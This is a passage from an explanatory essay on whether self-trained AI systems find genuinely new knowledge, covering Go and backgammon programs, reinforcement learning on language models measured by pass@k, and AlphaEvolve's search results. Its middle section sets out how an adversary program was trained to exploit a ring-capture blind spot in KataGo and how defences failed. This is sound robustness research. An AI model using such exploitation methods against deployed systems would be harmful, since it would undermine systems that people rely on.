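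This is good evidence that the starting point matters, but it doesn't prove that StarCraft II is unlearnable without human games. The test used far less training than the full 44-day program, and a better method of exploration might succeed. Learning from human games also didn't limit AlphaStar to the skill of the players it imitated. The professional player Diego Schwimer called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. Another professional, Dario Wünsch, who helped develop it, said its control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve.

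### Whether the discoveries were new to people

A program that learns by itself may only rediscover what people already know. During training, AlphaZero found and often played the twelve most popular human chess openings, and AlphaGo Zero had earlier rediscovered professional corner sequences in Go.

TD-Gammon is a clearer case of novelty. For about thirty years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had nearly always moved a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This "slotting" play risks a hit for a quick chance at a strong position. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two back checkers higher, and when it played out each option thousands of times with different dice, splitting did better. A few top players tried it after Robertie published the analysis in 1992, and some did well in tournaments. By 1995, slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. The players' success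 is useful independent support because the program that recommended splitting had also run the test.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion game patterns and compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these were more closely associated with good decisions than earlier new moves had been.

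Some of this improvement may just be memorisation, since a player who copies a program's moves will score well when a similar program rates them. It is also hard to separate the programs' influence from other changes in professional Go. But copying would still be evidence that the programs found new moves, since players would otherwise have had nothing to copy.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues deliberately tried to teach people AlphaZero's knowledge. They developed a method for extracting chess concepts from the program's internal workings and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four got better at solving positions of this kind. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack but can learn. Four players are too few to show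 how well the method would work in general, and solving selected positions is easier than winning games, where nobody tells a player which concept applies.

### The weak spot in a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

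The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The new adversary won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

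The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until a move before the capture. A strong Go player who co-wrote the paper learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without any computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win.

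KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning and lost all 50 games in one test. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended program, it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first, an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them, over nine rounds. In the second, they trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that doesn't use convolution, in case KataGo's use of convolution caused the weakness.

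| Program under attack | New adversary's win rate | Positions the program searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| The same version, with a different adversary | 65% | 4,096 |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| The same version, with a different adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
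| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made the attacks harder but didn't stop them. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had met, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81 per cent at the lower search setting. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. All but one of the adversaries in the table won by capturing a ring, although the ring's shape varied. These variations look much the same to a person and are equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general principle.

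The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because an opponent identical to the learner has the same blind spots and never exploits them. Tesauro warned in 1995 that a program learning by self-play in a game without dice might see only a narrow range of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that works well against itself. But self-play can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo still failed after training on many examples of the attack. Tseng and colleagues also mention a possible weakness in deep learning more generally.

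AlphaStar's designers had tried to prevent this problem by training it in a *league* that included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Tseng and colleagues think such methods might also make Go programs more robust. But the nine-round arms race was based on a similar idea and wasn't enough, partly because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Vinyals and colleagues say their online matches did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses.

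KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it beats the best human players at normal Go. But amateurs can beat the adversary, the adversary can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat professionals, so no single rating can describe all these players. A program that outperforms humans may also lack some of what they know about the game. After many millions of games, KataGo could not reliably see when a ring of stones was in danger, which any amateur can learn to do.

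The attack is also a discovery itself. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. A program found it by trial and error, and people learned it by studying the program's games, much as backgammon players had learned from TD-Gammon. Self-play had not exposed the weakness, but the same kind of learning found it once the program was rewarded for beating KataGo.

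## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and learned good play only from its own games, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a large part of what people have written. If the language model's scores then improve, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. If the initial model and the feedback limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, training should help a lot with problems the model occasionally gets right and very little with problems it never gets right.

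### Checked answers and the pass@k test

The usual method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Developers collect maths problems with known numerical answers, or coding tasks with tests, and a checker gives each of the model's answers a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Developers don't show the model worked solutions, and in maths the reward usually depends only on the final answer.

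A higher average score doesn't show which kind of improvement has happened. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems one time in ten, and after training solves each of them half the time. Its score has risen from 10 to 50 per cent, but it hasn't solved any problem it couldn't solve before. Researchers therefore use *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each independent attempt,

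pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time has a pass@256 of about 92 per cent. So pass@256 is closer to a count of the problems the model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how often its first answer is right.

Making exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually make a larger number, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include at least one correct answer:

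1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

### When the base model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The main experiments tested open Qwen and Llama models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on six maths benchmarks. Other experiments covered coding and problems with pictures.

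The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, another trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model, but the base model still overtook it.

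The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could also solve. Of the 30 AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. On 821 competition problems kept out of the training set, its first-attempt score nearly tripled while its coverage slowly shrank.

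| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The shrinkage isn't inevitable. Three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left pass@256 on these problems very slightly above the base model's. The stronger result is that none of the six raised it by as much as one point, although all more than doubled pass@1.

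To find out whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues measured its *perplexity* under the base model. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>))

where *x* is the problem and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*T*</sub> are the tokens of the answer. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, in the range of the answers the base model was most inclined to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contained these lines of reasoning.

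This is the weakest part of their evidence. It covers only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, and an average over tokens can stay low even when a few crucial tokens are very unlikely. Suppose a 1,000-token answer is completely predictable except for five tokens, each of which the base model would choose one time in a hundred. Its perplexity is about 1.02, close to the minimum of 1, yet the base model would write it only once in ten billion attempts.

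*Distillation*, which means training a model on answers written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-weight model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every *k*, so the small model could learn more than reinforcement learning had taught it. But DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show where its ability came from.

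### Why a problem with no successes teaches nothing

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain part of this result with a short calculation. In the most common training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer *i* gets a weight, called its *advantage*, that compares its reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> with the group's average:

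*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *r̄* is the average reward, *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one answer out of 16 is correct, it gets a weight of about 3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26, so the rare success pulls hard on the model. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to that update.

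The chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>, which is high for any problem the model seldom solves.

| Chance of success per attempt | All 16 attempts fail | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 19% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 2.5% |

If a model has a 1-in-100 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the problem counts as solvable on the pass@256 test, but 85 per cent of the groups of attempts sampled for it in training contain no success. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model and may make its rare successful approach even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of coverage to problems like this, which the base model solves unreliably but can solve with repeated attempts. The paper's proposed remedy preserves such solutions but doesn't find new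 ones.

The argument is correct for a single group of attempts, but not for training as a whole. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 groups of 16 attempts give it about an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once, though this takes a lot of compute. More importantly, the model uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns from problems it can solve may raise its chance of solving one it has never solved. That problem can then contribute to training too.

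### Problems just out of reach

Experiments with commercial or open models can't easily settle whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, because nobody knows exactly what the models were trained on beforehand. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models, with 100 million weights, from scratch on artificial word problems. (Xiang Yue was not part of the earlier study.) A problem might ask for the number of animals in a zoo, given how several quantities depend on each other. Problems that needed more arithmetic operations counted as harder, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

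The base model learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14, and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained copies of the model with reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges. Training on problems with 2 to 10 operations raised pass@1 on those problems but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent, both on those problems and on the ones with 15 to 20. The model became able to solve problems longer than any it had seen in either stage of training.

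Zhang, Neubig and Yue call this range the model's *edge of competence*, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They think it explains why earlier studies disagreed. Base models have already been trained on a lot of material like ordinary maths and coding benchmarks, so there is less room for improvement on those, whereas researchers who used unfamiliar artificial tasks reported new abilities.

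In a second experiment, the researchers wrote problems with the same underlying arithmetic in two settings, such as a zoo and a school. The first stage of training included problems of all lengths in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other. When the second setting made up none or 0.1 per cent of this training data, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to that setting. When it made up 1 per cent, the skill transferred, even to problems with 20 operations.

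The model needed to see enough simple problems in the new setting, but no hard ones. That is a much weaker requirement than already having the answer. One per cent is also more data than it sounds. The models read 10 billion tokens, so if the percentage refers to tokens, it is about 100 million. The threshold comes from models thousands of times smaller than those in commercial use, so the exact figure probably doesn't apply to the larger ones.

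### Getting each step right more often

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest how practice on easy problems can make hard ones solvable. If a problem has five steps and a model has a 30 per cent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all five right is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.24 per cent. If training raises the chance for each step to 70 per cent, a little more than double, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 17 per cent, about seventy times what it was.

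One study tested this with four invented systems of symbols. One system imitates a three-rotor Enigma machine, and the model has to work out the result of combining two settings. Reinforcement learning covered only single operations, while the test required chains of two to five, so the models were never rewarded for solving the kind of problem in the test. Yet of the test problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models succeeded at least one time in eight on 22.6 per cent. Within that 22.6 per cent, their average success rate was about 60 per cent.

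These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something useful that repeated sampling hadn't found. Whether it counts as new depends on how a model's ability is defined. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model's ability if 128 attempts all fail. By their own arithmetic, a model with a 0.24 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 27 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts on some benchmarks, and by that standard the base model would be able to solve most such problems.

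Training also made some models worse at single operations they had previously mastered. This decline was larger in the Llama and Gemma models than in the Qwen models. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it can weaken a skill that matters in few problems if doing so strengthens one that matters in many.

### A few examples from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to train language models on problems that the models never solved. They gave each model up to 256 attempts at every training problem and selected a few that it solved very rarely or never. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to these, and the weaker model learned from them before ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated the process three times, with only 20 to 43 worked solutions per round.

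Across five models and three maths benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed to solve 538 test problems within 256 attempts. Afterwards, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts about a quarter of the time.

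The method used impressively few worked solutions, but they came from an outside teacher. In the analogy of the lock with 100 switches, the teacher set a few of the switches. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's examples, so it can't separate their effect from that of the reinforcement learning that followed. Results for ordinary reinforcement learning also varied widely around the average. On Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12 to 37 per cent without any teacher, slightly more than the teacher-assisted method achieved.

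### Which choices training changes

Another approach is to find where a trained model departs from its base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the two side by side on 120 AIME problems and compared their most probable choices at each token. The base model wrote each token unless these choices differed, in which case the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

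When the trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens and the base model supplied the rest, the combination recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from training. The base model got 10.0 per cent of the problems right at the first attempt, the combination 18.4 per cent and the trained model 19.3 per cent. Some of the improvement was superficial. Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, recovered 35 per cent of the gain.

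The later choices mattered more and were harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" and then checks its work, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule. This cut the base model's score by more than half. Most of the trained model's substitutions were ordinary changes of wording that were useful because of where they appeared. The trained model seems to have learned when to stop and check, or when to start a different line of argument.

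Four per cent is a small share, but the combined answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so it amounts to about 250 choices in each. Perplexity can miss this pattern, in which the base model writes almost all of the answer without help but is unlikely to make all the right choices by itself.

The combination also solved more problems with repeated attempts. At *k* = 256, it solved 67.5 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for both the base and trained models. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. The trained model's choices are evidently more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, because training also made its answers less varied, which limits the gain from repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show reinforcement learning created reasoning the base model could never have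 produced.

### What the scores measure

The case against new abilities relies heavily on pass@*k* at large *k*, and a model can do well on that test by guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Random guessing among these values would solve 99 per cent of the problems within 128 attempts at each. More generally, if a model has any chance of solving each problem, its pass@*k* approaches 100 per cent as *k* grows.

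Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training examples, a base model solved 15 per cent of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1 per cent at least four-fifths of the time. The figures were 23 and 12 per cent after standard reinforcement learning, and 34 and 23 per cent with a method designed to keep answers varied. By this measure, the trained models solve a wider range of problems than the base model.

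Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems from a school maths dataset and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The curves also crossed in coding, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Checking the reasoning automatically is also hard. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes research in which AI judges accepted up to half of a set of solutions that had correct answers but invalid reasoning.

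Which measure is better depends on whether the answers can be checked when the model is in use. In formal proof they can, so one success in a thousand attempts is enough, and pass@1,000 is a useful measure. When a patient asks a medical question, one correct answer in a thousand is useless because nobody knows which it is. A model whose success rate per attempt rises from 1 to 60 per cent has therefore gained a great deal for medical questions but rather little for formal proof.

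Scores can also change because of the limit on an answer's length. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their starting models, which already wrote out long reasoning before this training. It divided each change in score into *finishing* (answering before the limit), *reliability* (being right once finished) and *reach* (solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse). With tight limits, finishing made up 82 per cent of the change. When models had enough room to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

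Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5 per cent still counted as evidence of new abilities after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. Yang's method should make new abilities easy to find, because it treats a problem as unsolved after only eight failed attempts. The 20 models include one from a research programme that had reported new abilities after unusually long training.

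Yang's result also raises a doubt about the 9.8-point gain with a teacher. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems and 12 per cent of the 2025 ones within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues measured 68 per cent over four years of the contest for Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that Alibaba trained further to make Qwen3-8B. The most likely explanation is a difference in test conditions, such as length limits or the required answer format. If so, the model may already have been able to solve some of the problems that became "solvable", but not in the required form.

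### What "already present" means

A language model can in principle produce a text without being able to write it in any practical sense. It gives every possible next token some probability, so any text could come up, including proofs that nobody has found. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network likewise gave every legal move some chance, so it could have played a perfect game by accident. But with about 250 legal moves a turn, a particular 200-move game would come up roughly once in 10<sup>480</sup> attempts, so no one would say that the network could already play Go.

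So a claim that a model already had an ability means little unless it specifies the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, but they consider it significant that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts. By that standard, they found that reinforcement learning, as used in early 2025, mostly made models succeed often on problems they had previously solved in around one in a hundred or one in a thousand attempts. That is a real limit on those methods, but it doesn't prove that longer training couldn't go further. Once a model has learned to solve those problems, it may start to solve harder ones about once in a thousand attempts. AlphaGo Zero progressed from random moves to superhuman play through a series of such small improvements.

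Self-play and lookahead made it easier for Go programs to keep improving. With a language model, someone has to keep finding or writing problems at the limit of its ability as it improves.

Reinforcement learning could take a language model beyond what people have done without taking it beyond the limits of its base model. A base model has read far more than anyone could, and it may combine ideas that no person has put together. If it would produce a correct proof of an open problem once in 10,000 attempts, training that only made this proof more probable would still give people a proof they didn't have. Even if Yue and colleagues' result held without exception, trained models could still produce something new to people, though their abilities would depend on human writing.

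### Whether small models speak for large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and none discussed so far used more than 32 billion. It isn't obvious how size should affect the result. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and reports that the larger ones learned faster and ended with higher success rates. The smallest had trouble making any early progress when only success was rewarded, which fits the argument about groups without successes.

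A larger model has fewer problems left to learn from. *ReSI-Math* (2026) selected problems near the limit of what each of three versions of one model could solve. It found 69 for the version with 2 billion weights, 32 for 4 billion and 28 for 8 billion. A developer with a stronger model therefore needs harder problems, and one who reuses an old set will tend to see only improved consistency. There are exceptions, even among small models. With the training method in *INFUSER* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its base model on four maths benchmarks at every number of attempts up to 128, though on a test of general reasoning the base model overtook it at only four attempts.

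The amount of training differs even more than the size of the models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a single reinforcement-learning run that cost $2.6 million and used thousands of processors. One batch of its training data contained about 3 billion tokens, nearly a third of the total used in the first training stage of Zhang, Neubig and Yue's small models. The model's score on a software-engineering benchmark rose as spending increased. So reinforcement learning keeps raising scores at a scale the critics didn't test, but a higher average score could come from either kind of improvement.

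The decisive experiment would compare the pass@*k* scores of one of the strongest current models and its own base model, on problems so hard that the base model fails thousands of times. Outsiders can't run it because the leading American companies don't release those base models. The AI proofs of 2026 show that systems built on such models can find proofs no human had found, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, how much from existing text, and how much from making a very large number of attempts.

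## What search has found in engineering, algorithms and mathematics

A language model starts with so much human knowledge that it is hard to tell what its search adds. The evolutionary algorithms that engineers used in the 1990s and 2000s to design physical devices started with far less, working from random initial designs. Later searches, which used language models to propose candidates, have improved algorithms and mathematical records, and in 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

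### A circuit and an antenna

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a real chip to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. The chip was a grid of simple components, and a string of bits determined what each component did and how it connected to its neighbours. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to specify. His algorithm started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip, played it both tones, and scored it by the difference in output. It then made the next 50 strings from the better ones, with a few random changes.

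Thompson gave the circuit no clock, the regular pulse that digital circuits normally use to keep time. Each component reacts in billionths of a second, so it wasn't obvious that a hundred of them could time a tone thousands of times slower. After a few thousand generations, the circuit did this perfectly, using about a third of the components. Some of these had no wired path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They presumably affected the rest through the physics of the chip, and he could only partly explain how. When he loaded the same string onto another part of the chip, the circuit worked less well until he evolved it further.

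The tone detector that Thompson's search found was new, and the usual rules of digital design would have excluded it. But it didn't outperform engineers' designs, which can work on any chip. Thompson scored each circuit only on how it behaved on one chip in one laboratory, so the score didn't penalize circuits for relying on that chip's peculiarities.

NASA's evolved antenna did better by engineering standards. It flew in 2006 on the Space Technology 5 mission's three small satellites. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and their colleagues varied a set of instructions for building an antenna from wire, such as extending, turning or branching it. A simulator scored each shape by how well it would transmit in the required directions. People supplied the requirements, the instructions and the simulator, which was based on well-established physics. The winning shape looked like a bent paper clip. In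 laboratory tests, a pair of evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for a contractor's conventional pair. When the planned orbit changed, the team revised the scoring and had a new design in about a month.

So the antenna was new and better than the available human design. It also worked outside the simulator, because the equations for radio waves describe a bent wire accurately.

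### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

Algorithms are easier to search for than devices because a computer can often check them exactly. A good example is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third and takes up much of the computing in AI. The school method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. It gets the top-left entry of the answer like this:

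*c*<sub>11</sub> = (*a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>)(*b*<sub>11</sub> + *b*<sub>22</sub>) + (*a*<sub>12</sub> − *a*<sub>22</sub>)(*b*<sub>21</sub> + *b*<sub>22</sub>) − (*a*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>)*b*<sub>22</sub> + *a*<sub>22</sub>(*b*<sub>21</sub> − *b*<sub>11</sub>)

Most of this cancels, leaving the correct entry, *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>*b*<sub>21</sub>. This entry uses four multiplications, but the other entries reuse some of these products, so seven are enough for all four entries. Applying the method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

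Finding such a method amounts to solving

*T* = Σ<sub>*i*=1…*r*</sub> **u**<sub>*i*</sub> ⊗ **v**<sub>*i*</sub> ⊗ **w**<sub>*i*</sub>

*T* is a fixed three-dimensional table that records which products belong in which entries of the answer. Each of the *r* terms stands for one multiplication. The lists **u** and **v** determine how to combine the entries of the two matrices before multiplying, and **w** determines where to add the result. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying out the three lists to make a table the size of *T*. Anyone can check that a proposed method's terms add up to *T*, but finding a method with a small *r* is very hard.

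AlphaTensor, a 2022 DeepMind program, treated the search for matrix multiplication methods as a single-player game. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that it adapted AlphaZero, with a table representing the matrix product as the position, a multiplication as the move, and a reward for using few multiplications. It found a 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) reports that DeepMind conceded the approach was a dead end because the company could not extend it to other problems.

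DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was more general because it searched for programs. A language model repeatedly rewrote a short Python function that built a mathematical object, and an evaluator scored the object. A *cap set* is a collection of points with no three in a line, and FunSearch found larger ones than any previously known. Searching for programs favours objects with a short description, and many of the best objects in mathematics have one.

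Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a much larger version. The user writes a starting program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluation function that runs any version and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It draws a parent program and several others from a database of earlier attempts.
2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background or advice from the user.
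3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, as blocks of code to remove and blocks to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes and runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad programs cheaply.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, which favours high scores but also keeps some variety.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are evolutionary algorithms like Thompson's, except that a language model trained on large amounts of code generates the changes. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands.

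### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve looked for faster ways to multiply matrices by changing a program that searches for methods, rather than changing the methods directly. The starting program filled the lists **u**, **v** and **w** with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to reduce the error. Each program's score was based on the smallest number of multiplications at which it succeeded and how often it did so. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, penalties for large values, and a pull towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator rounded the resulting numbers so that it could check the method exactly.

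The resulting programs beat the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1), one found a method with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues write that in the 56 years since Strassen, nobody had found a method for ordinary arithmetic that used fewer than 49 and also worked on larger matrices divided into blocks. The reduction is small for a 4×4 matrix but grows when the method is applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large one. For matrices with about a million rows, which need ten levels of blocks, the new method takes 19 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

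People supplied the equation for *T*, the step-by-step search and the request for near-whole numbers. The code that AlphaEvolve changed already used complex numbers, so its designers had probably chosen them. This mattered because the first 48-multiplication method used complex numbers. The search was still difficult. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) reports 400 attempts to learn a 48-multiplication method from random starting values, and none succeeded. Mathematicians know only that the minimum number of multiplications lies between 34 and 48.

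Davis doubted that the result had much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the method could need up to 144 of them on ordinary matrices. Later the same month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, answered this objection by using the symmetries of the problem to turn AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one with only rational numbers. They also note that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, which weakens the claim to novelty somewhat. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduced the rounding errors, and *Substitution and quotient of the isotropy group action* (2026) gave an infinite family of rational methods, no two of them equivalent. People did much of this later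 work, starting from the one example that the search found.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. The search started from the existing rule and scored new ones in a simulator. The winning rule is a formula of a few lines that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it, unlike Thompson's circuit.

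### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). Most of the problems ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

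In *search mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that each get a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object so far, so one slow call to a language model can start a low-compute search through millions of candidates. In *generalizer mode*, it evolves one program that must work for many sizes of the problem, in the hope of finding a general pattern.

Generalizer mode produced a new result about *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible. In this version, space has finitely many points, whose coordinates run from 0 to *p* − 1 for a prime number *p*. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of

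¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

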